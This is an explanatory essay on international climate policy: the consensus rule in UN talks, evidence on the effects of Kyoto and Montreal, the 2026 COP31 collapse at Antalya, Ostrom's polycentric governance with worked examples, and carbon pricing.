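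At Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover all the large emitters. The leaders of the United States, China and a few other countries instead drafted a short accord under which each country would choose its own target. Several states objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord. But a year later in Cancún, states adopted most of its content.

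The Paris Agreement kept the self-chosen targets and made the procedure binding. A state has to submit a pledge and report on its progress, but missing its target doesn't in itself break the agreement. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

A summit's main decision first called for a move away from fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023, 31 years after the 1992 climate convention. At Glasgow in 2021, the draft had called for a phase-out of coal power without carbon capture, but the final text called for a "phasedown" with no deadline (Goodfellow, 2026, *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*). The Dubai decision covered all fossil fuels in energy systems but gave no dates for ending the use of any of them. It also set global goals of tripling renewable capacity and doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency by 2030.

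### Why there is no voting rule

The UNFCCC left the COP to adopt its own rules of procedure at its first meeting, in Berlin in 1995. The draft included Rule 42, which would have allowed a vote when consensus failed. Goodfellow, who campaigns for voting, writes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed this with advice from American lobbyists. Some rich donor countries also insisted on consensus for decisions about money. Adopting the rules required consensus, so the opponents of voting could block them. States have applied the draft rules without Rule 42 ever since.

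At the end of a COP, the president presents each proposed decision, checks for objections and brings down a gavel. A formal objection can stop the decision, and most important matters cannot be put to a vote instead (Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal, 2026, *Climate Negotiations Need a Floor for Progress*). But the president has some discretion. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president overruled Bolivia, the only country still objecting, on the grounds that consensus did not give one state a veto. Russia received similar treatment at Doha in 2012. A president could hardly overrule a large bloc in this way.

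The consensus rule mostly affects texts before the final session, because a government can get a text weakened by threatening to block it. At COP31, the first draft of the main decision had 144 paragraphs and included different states' demands, even those with no chance of success. The presidency said in a note that the text was "not intended to reflect consensus", according to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026). After a first draft, negotiators spend days removing whatever an influential state or bloc refuses to accept.

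### What Kyoto changed

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period met their targets, as Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016). Nine emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with allowances or credits from abroad. But compliance is weak evidence that the treaty reduced emissions. Heavy industry in Russia, Ukraine and eastern Europe had collapsed in the early 1990s, so those countries were far below their targets before they signed. The financial crisis of 2008 then lowered emissions elsewhere.

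To measure the Kyoto Protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. One method compares each country that had a target with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose emissions had followed the same path before Kyoto. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Maamoun (2019) used a method of this kind in *The Kyoto protocol* and found that the treaty had reduced its members' emissions by about 7 per cent. Almer and Winkler (2017) used a similar comparison for the largest emitters with targets and found hardly any effect.

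Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, also found a cut of about 7 per cent in domestic emissions, but no change in the countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. Imports had risen as a share of the footprint, which suggests that some emissions had moved abroad, the leakage that critics of partial agreements expect.

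Even the higher estimate is small on a global scale. The countries with targets produced roughly a fifth of the world's emissions by the end of the first period, so a 7 per cent cut came to about 1.4 per cent of the global total. Global emissions grew by more than that in an average year between 1990 and 2015.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. States first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within five years they had agreed to a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would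 be gone by 2065. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty prevented much warming too.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change in several ways. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and sell them at a profit, whereas an oil exporter can't easily replace its oil with another product. Refrigerator users hardly noticed the change. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply most of the world's energy.

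The United States, the largest producer, also had little reason to free-ride. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites an official American estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancers. In the ten-country example from the section on game theory, the equivalent would be a cut that costs a country 10 and returns it more than 600.

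The Montreal Protocol gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Non-members lost trade with members, while poorer members got more time to comply and money from a common fund. A two-thirds majority can also tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member. The climate talks have no such rule. States have normally reached consensus anyway, perhaps partly because a vote was possible.

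Some of the early cuts might have happened without a treaty. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) argued that the reductions countries made in the late 1980s matched what each would have chosen for its own benefit. If so, the protocol's first targets partly reflected what states already wanted. This explanation is less plausible for the later worldwide phase-out, which included countries that joined because of the fund and the trade rules.

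*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 224 evaluations of treaties in many fields. It found that trade and finance treaties usually worked, while most others, including environmental ones, did not. Enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results. States choose which treaties to enforce, though, so part of the link may reflect how much they wanted those treaties to succeed.

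The climate problem has since become a little more like the ozone problem, because cheap renewable energy can now replace fossil fuels in many uses (see the section on markets). But fossil fuel producers are still numerous and powerful, and no climate treaty restricts trade with outsiders. States have made more progress on hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. In 2016 they extended the Montreal Protocol to cover these gases, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

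### Where emissions stand

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares states' pledges with what the Paris goals require. The 2026 edition projects 2.6°C of warming this century if states carry out their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Both figures are above the central estimates of the tipping points for coral reefs, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and deep mixing in the Labrador Sea.

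The report's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives the cuts each goal would require relative to 2025, with ranges in brackets.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, fully carried out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Keeping peak warming below 2°C | 11% (0–23) | 24% (9–51) |
| Peaking at 1.7–1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% (15–36) | 45% (30–60) |

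The pledges would therefore deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035 to return to 1.5°C, and about half of the central estimate of the cut needed to stay below 2°C. Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible. UNEP now considers it too late to keep peak warming within a tenth of a degree of 1.5°C. Every further five years at today's emissions would add about 0.1°C to the peak.

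Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. The drop is far smaller than the margin of error, and it came from forests and land use, while fossil fuel emissions rose. Over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### Did Paris lower the forecast?

Defenders of the treaties compare today's projections with older ones. Simon Stiell, head of the UN climate secretariat, argues that without UN-led cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C, compared with 2.6°C if states fulfil their current pledges (Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*). On this view the treaties worked by steering national policy and investment, though they could not force anyone to cut emissions.

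The comparison exaggerates the improvement because it sets a forecast of what would have happened against what states have promised. The equivalent figure for today is the 2.8°C expected under current policies. The 4°C starting point is also uncertain. The first draft of the COP31 decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), attributed it only to "some projections". According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), changes in method account for part of the recent fall in the agency's estimates.

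Estimates from a single group are easier to compare. In December 2015 Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, expected about 3.6°C of warming under the policies then in place and 2.7°C if states kept their first Paris pledges. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C under current pledges. Policies have roughly caught up with the 2015 pledges, which is consistent with those pledges having guided governments. But the later pledges for 2030 and 2035 have hardly improved the outlook, and the group finds that progress has stalled for five years.

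Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. If the old rate had continued for another ten years, emissions would now be about 9 per cent higher, or more than 5 billion tonnes a year. Paris could account for all of that difference or very little of it, since cheap solar power, slower growth in coal use and domestic politics could have caused most of the slowdown. Nearly every state joined Paris, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members, as they could for Kyoto.

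Studies have tested separately whether climate treaties lead to national laws and whether those laws cut emissions. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2016), in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, found that Kyoto led to more climate laws only in countries with targets under it. Countries also passed more laws after hosting a climate summit or after other countries passed similar ones. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) estimated from data on 133 countries that climate laws passed since 1999 had lowered global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, about a sixth of that year's emissions from fossil fuels.

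So treaties seem to encourage some laws, and laws reduce emissions. Nobody has measured well how many of the laws would have passed anyway. Fankhauser and colleagues' result for similar laws abroad suggests that governments also learn from one another without a treaty, although the yearly summits may help them do it. Melnick's later study supports that result (see the section on game theory for both). The evidence supports some effect from Paris, but not Stiell's claim that cooperation removed more than a degree of warming.

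If the steering argument is right, it is also harder to compare treaties with decentralised action. A carbon tax that a government introduces to meet its Paris pledge would count as a success for both, so adding the estimated effects of treaties and national policies would count the same emission cuts twice.

### The United States leaves

Negotiators have repeatedly made concessions to keep the United States involved. They made the 1992 treaty's aim voluntary at its request, and they avoided binding emission targets in Paris partly so that an American president could join without a new Senate vote. The United States still withdrew from the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again on 27 January 2026. UNEP estimated that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

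The United States is now leaving the parent treaty too, which no country has done before. The UN received formal notice in February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (Schonhardt 2026, *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*). The immediate effect may be small, since the country had already stopped attending important meetings and failed to submit its required emissions report in 2025 (Just Security).

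A future president could reverse the decision quickly. The United States would rejoin the UNFCCC 90 days after filing the papers, and could then rejoin the Paris Agreement in another 30. According to Just Security's analysis, the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so no new vote would be necessary. But leaving and returning this easily also makes American promises less reliable for other governments, which have to plan for decades.

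### The collapse at Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Unusually, Turkey held the presidency while Australia led the negotiations. The conference was due to end on 20 November but closed on the 22nd, making it the longest COP so far. It was also the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overarching political decision, usually called a cover decision.

The main dispute was over whether this text, the "Antalya pact", should repeat the Dubai call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The final draft recalled the Dubai decision "in its entirety" but did not quote the disputed words, and it gave carbon capture its own target. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) records that the EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize objected. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, who presided, told the closing session that he would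 not put forward another text.

On one account, the oil producers caused the failure. *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes a Saudi-led coalition, joined by Russia, that blocked any mention of fossil fuels against the wishes of more than 130 parties. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026), Australia's chief negotiator, Chris Bowen, later said that Saudi Arabia had insisted the words "must be out". Negotiators from several regions told Reuters that Saudi officials had unusually close access to the presidency.

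The opposing account blames the EU. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU threatened to walk out unless it got its wording. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, made a similar argument in Reuters' *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026), pointing out that the oil producers "were not the Parties that walked out". He also accused the EU of hypocrisy for delaying its own rules on methane from imported oil and gas.

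The two sides also disagree about numbers. Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal count 126 parties in favour of the fossil-fuel wording. Chatterjee and Kung, relying on unnamed sources, say that more than 100 developing countries did not support it. The UNFCCC has 198 parties, so the two counts can't both be right. The most likely explanation is that Chatterjee and Kung counted whole negotiating groups, including some members that had backed the wording individually.

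The accounts mostly agree on what happened. The EU and its allies insisted on including the disputed words, which oil producers would not accept. Which side is to blame depends on which should have given way. In earlier years the countries that wanted a stronger text had usually settled for a weaker one, as they did at Glasgow, but this time they used the veto themselves.

Money was a second cause. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on climate finance and the failure to settle a proposed $120 billion adaptation target. Restoring the fossil-fuel wording would not have satisfied every country that objected, because the Marshall Islands also opposed the draft's treatment of passing 1.5°C, including its support for carbon capture.

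The conference still adopted 46 formal decisions. States agreed on further work to measure progress in adaptation, a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans, and the gradual launch of a body to help workers and communities through the energy transition. They also moved the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a pledge to get 35 per cent of their final energy use from electricity by 2035.

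States could not agree on the items closer to the central problem. They put off both the programme for speeding up emission cuts and the guidance for future pledges until the next COP. This fits the free-riding theory, which predicts more trouble over emission cuts than over adaptation.

The cover decision would not have bound any state to cut emissions, so its loss probably has little direct effect on them. Any larger effect would come through expectations. How much the failure to repeat the Dubai wording matters therefore depends on whether that wording steered investment away from fossil fuels.

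### Would voting help?

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed that the COP should keep seeking consensus first, but decide by a three-quarters majority if that failed. Some decisions on finance would still need consensus. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that states put the proposal "in abeyance" on the first day of COP31, meaning that they did not discuss it. A separate item on how the talks make decisions also ended without agreement. Panama went further than the proposal and demanded simple majority voting, as in the UN General Assembly.

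A three-quarters rule might not have saved the fossil-fuel wording. With 126 votes in favour, it would have passed only if no more than 42 countries had voted against it:

126 / (126 + 42) = 0.75

With 60 opponents, the wording would have won 68 per cent of the vote and failed, though it would have passed easily under Panama's rule. A voting rule might do more good earlier in the talks, because a small group that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to offer a compromise.

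Introducing a voting rule is difficult for the same reason that states never adopted one. The COP could add the rule by consensus, which opponents can block. Or it could amend the convention, which already permits a three-quarters vote on amendments. At least three-quarters of the members would then have to ratify the change, which could take years. The change would apply only to countries that had accepted it, so Saudi Arabia could decline. Even a working majority rule would not remove the incentive to free-ride.

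On 3 December, Stiell announced reforms that the secretariat can make without new powers. It will plan across several summits instead of treating each separately, advise host countries more actively and conduct diplomacy year-round. It will also follow up more closely on existing commitments and improve its public record of what companies, cities and other groups have done. The reforms do not end the consensus requirement, as The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports, but Stiell offered to support any further reform that states ask for.

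These steps could prevent some organisational failures, such as those at Antalya, where negotiators waited from 19 November until the early hours of the 22nd for new texts, according to Chatterjee and Kung. But better planning would not have changed what Saudi Arabia or the EU was willing to accept. The EU is now pressing for a deeper overhaul of the summits while relying on smaller coalitions to make progress on fossil fuels, according to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026).

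## The theoretical case for many centres of action, and its limits

Smaller coalitions still need governments to agree with one another. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2009) proposed a broader alternative. She argued that households, cities, regions and countries should all start cutting emissions without waiting for a global agreement. In this polycentric arrangement, many decision-making bodies at different levels act partly independently and adjust to one another.

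### Ostrom's argument

The idea came from research on American cities. In the 1950s many scholars thought that metropolitan areas with dozens of small governments were chaotic and inefficient. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this by comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) reports that they never found a large department that served residents better than the smaller ones in the same area. But larger units did better at services with wide effects or economies of scale. Climate change affects the whole world, so the police studies support dividing the work between levels more than leaving it to the smallest units.

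Ostrom's first reason for applying the idea to climate change was that cutting emissions often brings local benefits. She cites an estimate that families could reduce their energy use and emissions by about 30 per cent through better insulation and more efficient cars. Many don't because they would have to pay up front. Berkeley, in California, offered to finance solar panels and insulation and let owners repay the money over 20 years through their property tax. Applicants claimed the $1.5 million pilot fund within ten minutes. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much the scheme reduced emissions.

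Trust was another reason. People are more willing to make a sacrifice if they believe others are doing the same, and they can check this more easily in their own town than on the other side of the world. A government also spends less on enforcement when citizens think that a rule is fair and that most people obey it.

Many centres of action can also try many policies at once, and Ostrom argued that "without trial and error, learning cannot occur". How much anyone learns depends on how they measure the results. A utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 randomly chosen customers a statement comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. These customers used 2 per cent less energy than those who received ordinary bills, and because the choice was random, the statement probably caused the difference. Ostrom also cites a 20 per cent fall in London's carbon dioxide after the city began charging drivers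 to enter the centre. That figure comes from Wikipedia and includes the effect of better vehicle technology, so it is weak evidence of the charge's effect.

A single worldwide policy, by contrast, can spread its mistakes everywhere. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for cuts that would have cost about €100 million, and some factories seem to have made the gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. Ostrom accepted that there had been good policies and disasters at every level, including the local one.

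### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

Ostrom's main evidence that people can cooperate without an outside authority came from communities that made and enforced their own rules for a shared resource.

The clearest figures come from *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005), a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Forests were in better condition where the users regularly watched for rule-breaking and punished it. This enforcement was more closely linked to forest condition than how well the members knew and trusted one another, how much they depended on the forest or whether they had a formal organisation. The result is a correlation, and people may guard a forest more carefully because it is in good condition. However, foresters' assessments supported the result as well as the users' own, so it doesn't rely only on users judging their own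 work.

Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), describes a comparison of more than 200 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own canals generally kept them in better repair than government agencies did, and got more water to the fields at the far end, often with cruder equipment. The comparison may overstate the farmers' success, because canals they failed to maintain could have disappeared before anyone counted them.

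The fisheries in the World Bank paper are mostly examples of large authorities failing. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were about to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own model of the stock, which scientists later found to be flawed, and the cod collapsed in 1992. The European Union sets fishing policy centrally, and 22 per cent of the 2003 catch from the stocks it managed came from those too small to fish sustainably. These cases are good reasons to listen to local people, but they don't show that local control would have saved the fish.

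One of Ostrom's examples even counts against decentralisation. In 1982 the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states control of waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Many governments then subsidised larger fleets, and overfishing got worse in some places. Ostrom presents this as a failure of large units, but the change also moved power down from the international level to the national one.

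### From a village forest to the atmosphere

Ostrom conceded that such problems are much easier to solve for a small shared resource than for the global one. The differences between the two affect most of the conditions that made local management work.

| | Village forest or canal | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from restraint | Mostly the users | Everyone, including later generations |
| Keeping outsiders out | Often possible | Impossible |
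| Noticing rule-breakers | Neighbours see a felled tree | States rely largely on one another's reports |
| Punishing them | Fines or loss of access | No authority over states |
| Seeing whether the rules work | Within a few years | Over decades, and perhaps only after crossing a threshold |

The first two rows matter most. In a village of 50 families that share a forest equally, each family gets 2 per cent of the benefit of leaving a tree standing, and the village can stop strangers from cutting it down. The village can therefore keep its forest by managing it well. A large city might get 0.1 per cent of the benefit of cutting its emissions, and it has no way to stop other cities from emitting more, so it could eliminate its emissions and still suffer the same climate change as everyone else.

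The findings about behaviour carry over better. People cooperate more when they can talk, watch one another and expect to meet again, and this could apply within a city, an industry or a small group of large emitters. Such cooperation helps those groups carry out what they have decided to do, but it doesn't give them a reason to count benefits to the rest of the world, and Ostrom never claimed that it did.

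### What a city would choose

Suppose a city can replace its old heating systems for 100. The city would gain 90 from cleaner air and lower fuel bills, and the world would gain 300 in climate benefits, of which the city would receive 0.3. The total benefit is 390, but the city declines because it would pay 100 and get back only 90.3. A small change in the city's costs or benefits could reverse that decision.

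| Situation | Cost to the city | Benefit to the city | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 100 | 90.3 | No |
| Cost falls to 80 | 80 | 90.3 | Yes |
| Local benefits rise to 100 | 100 | 100.3 | Yes |
| National government pays 10 | 90 | 90.3 | Yes |
| World benefits rise tenfold to 3,000 | 100 | 93 | No |

Local decision-makers go ahead with projects whose local benefits exceed their local costs. Cheaper technology, cleaner air and grants therefore all affect which projects go ahead, while even a very large increase in the benefit to the world has little effect. A grant of 10 from a national government would secure a project with a net value of 290, so small grants can achieve a great deal when local benefits almost cover local costs.

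Cities would also not prioritise the projects that do most to protect the climate. A city would build a cycle path that costs 50 and brings 60 in local benefits, even if the path were worth only 20 to the world. Cleaning up a cement works for the same price might be worth 2,000 to the world but bring only 5 in local benefits. Adding its share of the global benefit, the city would get only 7 in all, so it would not pay for the cleanup.

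The cities could all gain from a deal among themselves, but each would have the same incentive to free-ride that countries face. If 1,000 identical cities all carried out the heating project, each would spend 100 and receive 0.3 from every project, or 300, plus its own 90. A city that dropped out while the others continued would be 9.7 better off than if it had stayed in.

### Trust between large emitters

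Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, thought that Ostrom had not fully explained how having many centres of action would lead to better results. He argued that frequent contact builds trust. Negotiators who talk often and keep small promises gain a reputation for reliability, which makes their larger promises believable. UN summits are a poor setting for this because they involve thousands of people and much of the bargaining is public.

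Suppose two large emitters are each considering a cut that costs 10. If both make it, each gets a benefit worth 16, but if only one does, the effect is too small to be worth anything. Cutting is then worthwhile for a government that thinks the other is more than 62.5 per cent likely to cut too, since 0.625 × 16 = 10. Talks that raised its estimate from 50 to 70 per cent would change its decision. Trust is less useful in the ten-country example from the section on game theory, where a country is better off not cutting even if it is certain that the others will. There it helps only if the countries expect to deal with one another again and would respond in kind.

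Cole's main example is the working group on climate change that the United States and China set up in April 2013. After nine months of quiet talks between officials, the two presidents announced in November 2014 that the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and that China's would peak by 2030. They hoped to encourage a global agreement, which followed in Paris a year later. Cole warned that an American election could reverse the policy. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, so the trust between officials did not bind their successors. The example also involves two national governments, so it supports talks among a few large emitters rather than action by cities or firms.

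### Learning from many trials

*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* expands Ostrom's case, listing six advantages of a polycentric approach over one in which national governments try to direct climate policy centrally. Decision-makers both compete and cooperate. Citizens see policies as more legitimate and help to carry them out. Places learn from one another's experiments, the system as a whole is more robust, and good results can emerge without anyone planning them.

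The last advantage recalls the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people, but that prices let them act on it anyway. A builder who sees the price of copper rise will use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. But carbon dioxide emissions have no price to guide the builder unless a government charges for them. Hayek's argument gives good reason to let firms decide how to cut emissions, but little reason to expect them to cut enough without public policy.

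Robustness is also a limited benefit, because having many programmes protects against losing all the emissions cuts but doesn't increase the expected total. If a single national programme has a 30 per cent chance of repeal, five independent regional programmes of the same total size, each with that same chance, have only a 0.2 per cent chance of all being repealed. On average, though, the country would still lose 30 per cent of the cuts.

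The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor place local trials inside a wider agreement. In their view, diplomats have treated climate change as a dispute among shepherds over who should reduce their flock on an overgrazed pasture. Sabel and Victor, in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), think the shepherds should instead work together to breed sheep that eat less grass. Nobody yet knows the best way to make clean steel or run ships without oil, so governments can't sensibly promise exact results in advance. Global commitments should come at the end of the process. Sabel and Victor call their alternative experimentalist governance, and it works roughly as follows:

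1. A group of willing governments and firms agrees on a broad goal without settling how to reach it.
2. Firms and local regulators in each industry try different methods. Victor told Brookings (2022) that they often do this together because acting alone is too risky.
3. Others with relevant experience review the results.
4. The group tightens or relaxes its targets in the light of what it has learned.
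5. Once a method works, it becomes the standard, and those who refuse to adopt it risk losing access to important markets.

Their model is the Montreal Protocol. Their earlier essay in Boston Review, *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, describes how the protocol dealt with asthma inhalers, which used ozone-destroying gases to propel the medicine. A committee consulted doctors, drug companies and manufacturers in each country and allowed exemptions while firms looked for safe substitutes. When several firms had succeeded, the committee told the industry that the old inhalers would be banned.

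This is only partly decentralised. The essay calls purely bottom-up organisation "a recipe for churning and inaction". According to *Fixing the Climate with Experimentalist Governance?* (Annicchiarico, Baratta and colleagues, 2023), the book's premise is that no response to climate change will succeed without international cooperation. Sabel and Victor criticise the Paris Agreement for organising information by country instead of by industry and for ruling out intrusive reviews. They still want to keep the agreement, because its goals give governments and campaigners a legitimate reason to punish those who do nothing.

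In *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni doubts that the ozone model can work for fossil fuels. Battistoni notes that the world's production of CFCs was worth $2.2 billion in 1987, while the oil and gas industry had revenues of $2.5 trillion in 2019. After adjusting for inflation, the oil and gas figure is roughly 500 times larger. Oil companies have also fought regulation for decades, and they lack the profitable substitutes that the chemical firms had. Sabel and Victor reply that interests can change, and that problem-solving and politics are inseparable in a transition this uncertain. A successful trial can create an industry that lobbies for the next step. This is plausible where clean technology is already profitable, but the fifth step still requires a government willing to close its market to powerful firms.

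### Objections to relying on many small actors

Free-riding doesn't disappear when the actors are smaller. Ostrom called it a major problem, but replied that countries and firms would also try to free-ride under a global treaty. She was right, and this is a fair answer to anyone who expects a treaty to solve everything, but it doesn't give the city that declines the heating project a reason to accept it. Only a lower cost, a larger local benefit or outside money would do that.

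Leakage is a problem for any agreement that leaves some places out. It can happen through prices even if no factory moves, as when a ban on logging in one forest raises timber prices and encourages logging in another. If a region cuts 100 tonnes of emissions and 30 reappear elsewhere, global emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. Leakage usually cancels only part of the benefit of local action, and the share depends on the industry (see the section on markets). The spread of knowledge can have the opposite effect, when a technology that one region has paid to develop cuts emissions in others.

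Places also differ greatly in what they can do. Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, reviewed 28 empirical studies and found that national governments remain central because they set targets, provide money and enforce rules. Some local authorities in the EU did not know about funds they could apply for. Most of the local and national studies came from Europe, and cross-border climate initiatives are mainly headquartered there and in North America. A richer government can give a poorer city money and expertise, but the city's action then depends on a higher level of government. Competition for green jobs can also discourage cities from sharing what they have learned, so two of the six advantages may conflict.

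Nothing guarantees that the separate efforts will add up to enough. Ostrom wrote that the results were "slowly cumulating", and cited the 1,026 American mayors who had promised to cut emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, but a count of promises can't show that the total is enough. Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?* notes that little is known about how much the newer forms of governance cut emissions, partly because politicians are reluctant to pay for evaluations that might embarrass them. Defenders can point out that national pledges don't add up to enough either. Legal Planet's *Bottoms-Up! An Emerging New Governance System (2)* (2019) adds that a global policy may be untested when states adopt it and may not last. Both replies are reasons to use several approaches, but neither shows that the combined cuts will be enough.

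A separate objection to relying on markets is that they can't put a price on existential risk. Nobody could collect on an insurance policy against human extinction, and most of the people who would lose by it are not yet alive to buy one. Investors also give little weight to the distant future. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, preventing a loss of $100 trillion in 200 years would be worth only about $6 billion today. The objection is sound for markets that have to set the price themselves, but a government can decide how much risk is acceptable, impose a carbon price or a cap, and let firms find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. Governments may not judge such risks any better, though, and their record so far isn't encouraging.

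### Does abruptness strengthen the case?

The risk of abrupt change makes cutting emissions early more valuable, especially if the speed of warming affects the AMOC, but it hardly changes what a city will choose. The worldwide benefit of the heating project would have to rise from 300 to 10,000 before the city's own share covered the cost of 100. The risk is therefore a stronger argument for carbon prices, grants and agreements that make small actors take account of the wider benefit than for leaving the decision to them.

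It also weakens the argument from trial and error. A city can abandon a failed heating scheme and copy a better one, but the world can't cross a climate threshold and then try again. Trust also takes time to build, and Cole admits that it will probably not grow fast enough to avoid the need for considerable adaptation, intervention in the climate, or both.

The case for decentralised monitoring is stronger when change is abrupt, because early knowledge of a threshold is worth more if the change beyond it is fast. But relying on a single funder is risky, because detecting a slow loss of stability requires an unbroken record. Ostrom mentions an American network that measured fine particles in the air of 61 metropolitan areas from 1979 to 1983. It then stopped, and regular monitoring resumed only after 1997. A similar gap in measurements of the AMOC could hide the change scientists are looking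 for. It would be safer for several countries to share the cost under common standards than to rely on one volunteer or on a programme that needs every state's approval.

Abruptness strengthens the case for local preparation most of all. A town that already has food stocks, emergency plans and working relations with its neighbours can respond in days, while an international fund may take years to pay out. However, a sudden change could hit many places at once, leaving neighbours who had planned to help one another all in need of help. Towns can prepare for the first weeks of a food shortage, but they can't keep grain moving between continents if exporters close their borders.

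Abrupt climate change makes it more tempting for a country to intervene directly in the climate on its own, but no safer. Its attempt to stop one sudden change could impose another on everyone else (see the section on solar geoengineering).

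## Markets: measured effects of carbon prices, cheaper technology, offsets and insurance

A carbon price lets each firm decide how to cut its emissions, but only a government can make firms pay it. Cheaper technology, carbon offsets and insurance depend less directly on governments, though public policy has shaped all three.

### Taxes and permits

Under a carbon tax, the government sets a price for each tonne of emissions and firms decide how much to emit. In a permit market, also called cap and trade, the government limits total emissions, issues a permit for each tonne and lets firms trade the permits, so buyers and sellers set the price. In the EU's market, a firm without enough permits pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and must still hand over the missing permits.

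Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tonnes, and the government gives each of them 75 permits. The first can cut up to 50 tonnes at €20 a tonne, and the second can do so at €80. If each cut 25 tonnes, they would spend €2,500 between them. If the first instead cuts 50 tonnes and sells its 25 spare permits to the second for €50 each, the same total cut costs €1,000. The first station makes a profit of €250 and the second saves €750, and the government doesn't need to know either one's costs. A tax of €50 a tonne would produce the same cut, but a government that guessed the costs wrongly and charged €15 would get no cut.

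A fixed cap can also cancel out local efforts. If a city inside the EU market closes a coal-fired power station, other emitters can buy the permits the station no longer needs, and total emissions stay the same. The EU now cancels some surplus permits, which partly solves this problem. China's national market instead ties the number of permits to output, so emissions can rise if industry grows.

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, which cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Averaged over all emissions, including unpriced ones, the price is about $6 a tonne. Permit markets account for most of the coverage, and Japan, India and Vietnam launched national ones in 2026, according to ICAP (2026), a partnership of governments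 that run or plan such markets.

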